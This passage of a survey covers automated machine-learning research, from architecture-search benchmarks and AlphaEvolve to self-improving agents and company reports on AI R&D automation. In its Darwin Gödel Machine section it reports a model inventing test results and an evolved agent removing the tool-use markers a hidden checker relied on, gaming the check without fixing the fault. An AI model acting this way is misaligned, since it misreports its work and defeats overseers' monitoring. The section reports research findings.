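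Because these tables give a known score for every design, researchers can measure how far a search ends from the best one available, and can repeat the search enough times to average out luck. *NATS-Bench* (2020), an extension of NAS-Bench-201, runs search algorithms 500 times on each of its three datasets. It reports only three runs for methods that share weights, because these must still train their large network and can use the table only to look up the scores of the designs they choose.

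The tables also show the most that searching can add. In NAS-Bench-201, random search reached 93.70% accuracy on average and ageing evolution reached 93.92%, while the best design in the space scores 94.37%. A perfect search would have gained only 0.67 points over random search. White and colleagues call the search space perhaps the most essential ingredient of the field, and note that NAS-Bench-101 is based on two successful hand-designed networks, ResNet and Inception. The tables therefore give little evidence about searches in spaces where most designs are bad.

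### Searching under a speed or memory limit

Defenders of architecture search reply that accuracy alone is the wrong test. A phone app may have 80 milliseconds to process a picture, and engineers have much less experience of which layers run fast on a particular chip than of which layers are accurate. MnasNet, a Google search from 2018, measured each candidate's speed on a real phone and used the score

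$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{latency}}{\text{target}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

With a latency target of 80 milliseconds, a network with 75% accuracy that exactly meets the target scores 0.750. A network with 76% accuracy that takes 100 milliseconds scores slightly lower, at 0.748. Doubling the latency reduces the score by about 5%.

*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) tests this defence. Few random designs land near a chosen latency, so the researchers repeatedly drew random networks and kept only those within one millisecond of the target. They then compared the best with the result of a weight-sharing search. Training 15 to 30 random networks took about as much computation as one search. The outcome depended on the problem, but the search was substantially better on some large, realistic image classification and object detection tasks.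 The researchers, who worked at Google, had built the search method themselves, but their random baseline was strong.

In King and Leleu's experiments, the best networks for MNIST on ordinary processors combined convolutional and linear layers and were four to six layers deep. On noisy optical hardware, the best networks were shallow and wide, with almost no convolutions and no skip connections. An engineer who relied on experience with ordinary processors would probably have started with the wrong kind of network.

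### Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron

Language models have made this kind of search more valuable, because serving a popular model can cost more than training it. Recent systems start from a trained model and search for a version that is cheaper to run. NVIDIA's Puzzle (2024) did this with Meta's 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Puzzle allowed six options for the attention part and nine for the feed-forward part, including smaller versions and removing the part entirely. That gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models.

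Puzzle avoids searching most of that space by treating the layers as nearly independent. It trains each replacement part on its own to imitate the original, then measures how much quality the model loses with that one replacement and how fast the part runs on the target chip. An optimisation program then picks one option for each layer to keep the most quality within limits on memory and speed. Finally, the whole model trains briefly to imitate the original. The resulting model had 51 billion weights, fitted on a single H100 processor, ran up to 2.17 times as fast as the original and kept 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. Those numbers describe the whole process, including the retraining, so they don't show how much the choice of parts contributed.

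Jet-Nemotron, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2025, gives better evidence on that point. Standard attention stores data about every earlier word, which makes long texts slow to process. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size but tends to lose accuracy. Starting from a trained model, the team froze the feed-forward weights and trained a large network that offered both kinds of attention in every layer, much as ENAS had offered several operations. They then searched for the few layers where standard attention mattered most. Placing it in those layers gave clearly higher accuracy than spacing the same number of standard layers evenly, so the search did add something here. A further search set the dimensions of the linear layers while holding the size of the stored data constant, because that size affected speed more than the number of weights did.

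The two-billion-weight version generated text up to 53.6 times as fast as a comparable Qwen3 model on very long inputs, with similar or better accuracy. Most of that speed comes from linear attention, which people invented, but the search made it possible to use linear attention in nearly every layer without losing accuracy.

Newer work increasingly uses language models to propose designs. Four of the six papers listed in the proceedings of the *Sixth Workshop on Neural Architecture Search* (2026) mention language models in their titles. Some older lessons have carried over. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a system that tests at most 160 designs on short training runs, then retrains the best eight on the full schedule before choosing among them. The paper also includes a random-search version as a control.

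## What changes when a language model writes the candidates?

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, so it had to test thousands of candidates per second to find a few good ones. A language model trained on code can propose changes that a programmer would consider sensible, so each candidate is more likely to be worth testing. Lehman and colleagues built an early system of this kind, Evolution through Large Models. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes its language models as "intelligent mutation operators".

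### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built two of the best-known systems. Its researchers published FunSearch in *Nature* in January 2024, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented a more general successor. To start AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working first program, which can be crude, and an evaluator that scores programs. The person also marks which parts of the code may change. The system then repeats five steps:

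1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier programs and their scores, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put these programs, their scores and some instructions into a prompt.
3. Have a language model write a change, usually as a passage of code to find and a new passage to put in its place.
4. Apply the change and run the evaluator on the new program.
5. Add the program and its scores to the database.

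If the database kept only the highest scorers, its programs would soon be near copies of one another. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system therefore uses techniques such as islands and MAP-Elites. Islands are separate populations that only occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a 20-line program can survive even if an 80-line one scores higher.

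Novikov and colleagues illustrate one round with an image classifier that has three blocks of layers. The language model doubles the number of blocks, which lets the network learn more complex patterns but also makes overfitting more likely. To counter this, it switches the optimiser from Adam to AdamW and adds weight decay in the same edit. Random mutation would have had to produce the extra blocks and the optimiser change separately, and the search might have discarded the larger network before trying it with the new optimiser.

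The two systems share this loop but differ in scale:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files with hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Better results |
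| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background reading |
| Number of scores | One | One or several |

AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. To avoid wasting those hours, it can run easy tests first and drop programs that fail them. It can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts. This is a form of meta-evolution, in which a search changes parts of its own procedure. *EvoX* (2026) is a later study of meta-evolution.

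The search space is now nearly everything a programmer could write, but the language model does not sample it evenly. AutoML-Zero found backpropagation through search, whereas a language model that suggests AdamW was trained on text about it. That prior knowledge is useful to an engineer, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model has found a new method or reproduced a known one.

Ideas that look sensible often fail, so the system still relies heavily on the evaluator to find the ones that work. In the experiment log of *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent gave an image classifier a new final section based on linear attention, and accuracy fell from 77.65% to 62.93%. The agent kept another change to the attention mechanism that raised accuracy by 0.14 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

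AlphaEvolve cannot work on problems that need experiments done by hand, because it has no automatic way to score them. Writing a good evaluator can also be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### What AlphaEvolve did for Google

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. They also applied it to four engineering problems at Google. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) repeats the published figures for two of these.

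The first problem was scheduling. Google's Borg system decides which machine in a data centre should run each job, and AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for rating how well a machine suits a job. The formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The second problem was speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile sizes depend on the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a tiling rule that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the version Google's engineers wrote.

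A faster kernel shortens only its own part of a training run. If the kernel accounts for 5% of training time, making it 23% faster would shorten the whole run by slightly less than 1%. That is still a large saving when a run occupies thousands of chips for months. Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's candidates, so the system sped up the training of its own language model.

These are Google's own measurements of its private systems. Meta also reports its own results in *KernelEvolve* (2025), where a similar search made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut kernel development time from weeks to hours. Outsiders can test the general method more easily with *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

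### ASI-ARCH and the 105 designs

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), first released as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, applies the same kind of loop to whole architectures. Its system, ASI-ARCH, searches for new forms of linear attention, starting from a human design called DeltaNet. One group of language-model agents proposes a design and writes its code, another trains and debugs it, and a third analyses the result for use in later rounds. The proposing agent can also draw on about 150 notes from roughly 100 research papers.

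Each design's score averages three parts:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big]$$

The first two parts measure the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and in benchmark accuracy. The function $\sigma$ maps each to a value between 0 and 1, so that one extreme value cannot dominate. $J$ is a language model's rating of the design's simplicity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. As the search goes on, the $\sigma$ terms level off and $J$ counts for more. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage more varied designs.

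The search narrowed the candidates in three stages and used about 20,000 GPU hours, or 833 GPU days:

| Stage | Weights per model | Training text | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 150 | 105 called state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points |

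"State of the art" here refers to Xu and colleagues' own test with models of 340 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In the more informative final test, the best design averaged 52.01% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, another human design. These scores are the basis for the claim that ASI-ARCH achieved nearly three times Mamba2's gain over DeltaNet. But the weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points and scored below Mamba2.

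Most of the best design's gain came on benchmarks that had helped to select it. It beat DeltaNet by an average of 1.52 points on the eight accuracy tests used in the search, but by only 0.25 points on six new ones. Small differences in these averages may not mean much. Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, even though it ranks higher on the rating scale given to the language model. The drop in perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 17.00 to 15.77, is stronger evidence that the best design improved on DeltaNet.

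The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, used 42% to 99% more memory, and processed input text at little more than half its speed. Every design trained on the same amount of text. If they had trained for the same amount of time instead, DeltaNet could have trained on more text and might have matched the finalists' performance.

Xu and colleagues describe ASI-ARCH as a shift from "automated optimization" to "automated innovation". They used a language model to classify the ideas in the 105 designs by origin, and it attributed 48.6% to the research notes, 44.8% to lessons from earlier experiments and only 6.6% to original thinking. The successful designs mostly combined familiar parts, such as gates and convolutions. This is a modest kind of innovation, although the researchers consider it sensible in such a specialised field, and human designers work in much the same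 way.

The ASI-ARCH paper also presents the near-constant rate at which successful designs appeared as evidence that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. A search that learned nothing from its experiments could succeed at the same steady rate if its language model suggested good designs often enough. The evidence for the system's checks and debugging is better. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-ARCH produced a valid design 37.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose imitation of AlphaEvolve.

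### AIRA and a team of 16 agents

Researchers at Meta split the search into two levels (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*). AIRA-Compose arranges existing kinds of layer, while AIRA-Design writes new attention mechanisms and training scripts. AIRA-Compose has 11 agents and 24 hours of computing. Its agents combine attention, feed-forward layers and Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text (*AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design*, 2026, a summary of the work).

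The agents test arrangements with a few million weights, and the best ones are then scaled up to 350 million, one billion and three billion. This produced 14 architectures, some based on the Transformer alone and others combining it with Mamba. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* reports that at one billion weights they consistently beat Llama 3.2 and designs from Composer, another search system. Meta had not released the code or weights when the preprint appeared, according to the catalogue entry *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*. The entry also notes that people defined the design space, the building blocks and the tests. AIRA-Compose is therefore closer to traditional architecture search than ASI-ARCH is, with agents in place of the controller.

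People still set some of these boundaries in newer systems. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, a total of 80 research rounds. The agents can change how the candidate network stores, updates and reads its memory, but the network's depth, width and feed-forward layers are fixed. After each agent has had one turn, a formula selects the next agent based on both its past success and how few turns it has had.

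### Can a language model tune better than classical methods?

ASI-ARCH and AIRA do not show whether a language model is better than the older search methods at the same job. The most direct evidence comes from autoresearch, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. An agent receives the script that trains a language model with about 50 million weights. It rewrites the script, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and checks the result on held-back text. It then continues from the best version so far. In fewer than 100 trials, Karpathy's agent lowered the validation score to about 0.978 bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

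*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods in this set-up. The researchers automatically extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script, including the network's depth, several learning rates and the batch size, and set the allowed ranges by hand. Most methods could change only these settings, but a code-editing agent could rewrite the script. Every method started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991, and had three runs with 24 hours of training time each. Most of the language-model methods used a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, an open model. The researchers also tried stronger models in the code-editing agent and in Centaur, their own hybrid method.

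| Method | What it could change | Best score (average of three runs) | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
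| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent with Qwen | Any of the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO (Qwen as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation) | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent that suggests settings, with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

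When both could change only the 14 settings, the classical methods clearly beat Qwen. The agent that suggested settings did worse than random search because it made very small changes and barely improved on the starting point. A stronger model might do better, but Ferreira and colleagues did not test Opus in this role.

Letting the agent edit the code helped considerably. With Qwen, the code-editing agent came closer to the classical methods, which still reached a similar score about four times as fast. With Opus, it roughly matched them. Ferreira and colleagues write that it "still falls short of TPE", but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between runs. The timings favour the agents because they leave out the hours the language models spent writing suggestions.

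The table gives little support to another of the study's conclusions, that avoiding memory failures matters more than trying varied settings. The agent that suggested settings came last even though it almost never ran out of memory, while SMAC finished among the leaders despite running out in more than a third of its trials.

Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial, but in 30% of trials the language model is given the proposal and can replace it. The prompt includes the centre and spread of the distribution that CMA-ES draws from, the five best settings so far and the last 20 trials. CMA-ES then learns from the result, whichever of the two chose the settings. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and also chose a form of attention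 that uses less memory. The trial set a new best score for that run.

Only the Opus version has a convincing lead, and three runs on one task are weak evidence even for that. The Qwen version beat TPE by 0.0005, well within the variation between runs. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model chose the settings in 32% of trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions were no more productive than those of CMA-ES. Its main benefit may have been consistency, since Centaur's scores varied much less between runs than those of CMA-ES alone, which ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829. Giving Qwen control of 80% of trials worsened the score to 0.9902, nearly as bad as at the start of the search.

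### Letting the language model draw the boundaries

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* presents AgentNAS, a system in which a language model designs a first network for the task and marks slots in it. A conventional architecture search then chooses what to put in the slots. The design builds on work by Ericsson and colleagues, who found that architecture search does better when it starts from networks designed by people. AgentNAS replaces the human designer with a language model. One of its test problems is Darcy flow, which describes how fluid moves through porous material and differs greatly from the image collections that most search spaces suit.

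This division of work fits the evidence from the tuning study. The language model uses its general knowledge to propose a structure, and a conventional algorithm keeps track of the trials. AgentNAS also automates the design of the search space, the step that probably contributed most to earlier successes. On a familiar kind of task, however, the language model may largely reproduce search spaces that people have already published.

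### An agent that rewrites its own code

In all these systems, the program that runs the search stays the same while the candidates change. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more radical design, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

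The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. That software gives the model its instructions and lets it run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have produced few children.
2. Have the parent examine the logs of its own test results and propose one new feature for itself.
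3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test the child on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child that scores below its parent can stay in the archive, because its new feature may help a later descendant. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, scored below their own parents.

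Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On a subset of 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When the researchers tested the best agent on all of Polyglot, it solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Part of the apparent gain came from selecting an agent that got lucky on a small set of tasks. The SWE-bench figure comes from at most 200 tasks and may be too high for the same reason.

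Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications. Its weights stayed fixed, and the improvements came from changes in how the agents used a model. For instance, the original agent had to replace a whole file to change one line, and a descendant gained a tool for replacing a single passage. Later agents attempted each task several times and had a language model choose the best attempt. The changes also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

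Two comparisons tested whether the design mattered. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so better agents could not help build their successors. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the second, the DGM kept only the latest agent, so one bad modification held back everything after it. Both versions finished with lower scores than the full system. But one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent was still behind the leading commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate software around them on such benchmarks, which would leave the DGM less to improve.

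People wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not change them. Later systems have changed those rules. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent partly by how well all its descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* lists others, such as Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure for making modifications.

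In a separate experiment, the DGM raised its score without solving the problem it was given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests, and made up the results, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM 150 rounds to stop this. The agents' software added special markers to the record of every real tool use. The model tended to copy those markers when it made up a tool use, so a checking program searched the model's own text for them.

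One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing how often the model invented results. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications by removing the markers from its records, which it had been told to leave alone. The checking program then found nothing, although the model was still inventing results. The researchers had hidden the checking code because agents cheated this way more often when they could read it.

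## How much of AI development can AI agents now do?

In every search described so far, the system tried to raise a score, such as validation accuracy or the share of programming tasks solved. People chose the score and wrote the program that measured it. Much AI research takes place outside such searches. Someone has to decide which questions deserve computing time, get the code running on a cluster, notice when a training run goes wrong and work out what a disappointing result means. Coding agents have started to do this work too, which is known as AI R&D automation.

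Most of the evidence on how much of AI development agents can now do comes from the companies that build them. Independent tests are fewer and smaller. Their results are broadly consistent with the companies' evidence that agents are good engineers, but give more reason to doubt that agents are good researchers.

### Engineering tasks with a score

MLE-bench comes closest to traditional AutoML. It tests an agent on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and compares its results with those of the human entrants. If the bank had posted its loan table on Kaggle, the agent would have to clean the columns, choose a method, write the training code and submit predictions. The organisers would already have decided what counts as a default and how to measure the error.

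*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several other benchmarks of this type. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. PostTrainBench gives agents a fixed time to train a small language model further so that it answers test questions better. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate on this benchmark rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

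Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also tests how much its models can speed up a piece of training code. They made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These multiples depend partly on how slow the original code was, so they don't show that Anthropic could speed up its real training runs 52-fold. AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of a kernel that Google's engineers had already worked on is probably a better guide to how much faster production code can still get.

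People can sometimes turn an open research question into a scored task. One problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors. Researchers study a stand-in for this problem by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. Kirgis and colleagues describe a 2026 project, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which parallel agents looked for better methods for this kind of training. The project scored the methods by how well the strong model performed afterward. Its developers report that the agents beat a limited human baseline.

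That is useful alignment research, but people had already defined a numerical score for the question, so the agents could search much as AlphaEvolve does. Other alignment questions are harder to score, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought to test.

### What OpenAI reports about its own researchers

The companies' internal figures cover messier work. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so it is hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal.

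In a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimates that the rate at which agents succeeded on their own at tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by type of work. The table combines three rates from OpenAI's introduction with two from a Russian news account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

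| Type of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

These differences in success rate affect how much time a researcher saves by delegating. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher must redo any failed attempt from scratch. At a 79% success rate, delegating the task takes an average of 1.1 hours of the researcher's time. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, and at 25% it takes 2.75, a saving of only 15 minutes. If checking took a full hour, delegating at a 25% success rate would take longer than doing the task without the agent.

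In September, OpenAI explained that it was measuring success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether a task succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, left out those where the classifier was uncertain, and sorted the rest by an estimate of how long a person would need. A language model's judgement can therefore affect both the measured success rate and the estimated task length. The tasks with a clear outcome may also differ from the rest, because it is easier to establish whether a program ran than whether an analysis drew the right conclusion.

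These earlier figures also counted tasks in which people had helped. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Changes in what researchers delegate can raise the success rate even if the agents do not improve. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring tasks, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference-code tasks, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%. OpenAI's September data show notable growth between January and August in monitoring and technical help, the two types of work with the highest success rates in the table. But researchers also gave agents longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would lower the rate if those tasks were harder. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia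 artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that delegation may explain part of the increase.

Even so, these success rates are low compared with benchmark results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. OpenAI's agents succeeded at slightly less than half of tasks that take four hours or less. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is much messier. He relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google, so the evidence is still self-reported, but he is an outsider and his conclusion is less flattering to the companies.

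### Whose ideas went into the new models?

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the core ideas in two recent models came from. Those who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they named. Agents helped implement those ideas.

GPT-6.2 Astra was released on the same day as the November report. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas for it in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes how a finished model responds, still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

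These accounts rely on memory, and it can be hard to tell who had an idea first in a long conversation. But they fit the September data, in which very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. According to Infobae, researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people have to review closely before using it at scale. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

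OpenAI's staff value the agents. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. For the heaviest-using tenth of researchers, the October figure was at least $23,000. When staff were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The dollar figures measure only how much people use the agents, though, and include failed attempts.

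Changes in how OpenAI's researchers work also suggest that agents are useful, without relying on a classifier or a survey. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main technical-support channel also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. Researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

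### Anthropic's index and an outside investigation

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% is work at the level Anthropic calls AL4, which Claude leads while people supervise.

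Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the projects. If the ratings exaggerate Claude's role, the index will be too high. Changing the rating model could also change the index even if the work stayed the same. Having people rate a sample of projects without knowing Claude's ratings would be a useful check.

METR provided some outside evidence on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Its researchers saw internal benchmark scores, surveys and documents, and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a summary reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating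 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

This evidence is only partly independent. METR reached its own conclusions, but it relied on data and staff that Anthropic made available. Anthropic could also redact anything from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the redactions protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers a roadmap, but he acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check.

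Personal estimates of productivity can differ widely from measured progress. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

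Both figures could be right. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, and The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But people are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those tools are far out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about current agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust the figure of 12.

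In a more recent survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group METR examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Instead of relying on self-reports, the research institute Epoch AI studied code that 41 core contributors had added to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

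### AI-written papers in peer review

Another way to test research ability is to have an AI system write a paper and submit it to reviewers who don't know who wrote it. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The system had generated the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Workshops usually have lower acceptance standards than the main conference.

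In the same year, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

The reviewers in these cases were independent, but the companies decided what to submit and what to disclose. A company can produce papers cheaply, submit many and announce only the successes. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, which makes its result more informative, although three is a very small sample.

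Peer review is an unreliable measure even for papers written by people. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, had two committees review some of that year's submissions separately. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

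Kirgis and colleagues designed a test to avoid these problems. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had written for NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, so it couldn't find the answers online or in its training data. Researchers who had worked on those papers then graded what the agent wrote. Most of the team work at universities or the UK AI Security Institute, and none is listed as working for a company that makes the agents.

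One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model such as TabPFN have changed. The bank would want such a warning if, for example, a recession made new borrowers unlike those in its table.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credits, its own computer and full web access. It could start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The people who ran the test fixed one fault in the software around the model, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but gave no guidance on either research question.

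The agents did the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent found and fixed the fault. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Both papers were clear rejections. David Africa gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen gave the tabular paper 1 and called its central argument "a huge leap", because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Both graders also found the papers very hard to read. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit at NeurIPS, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

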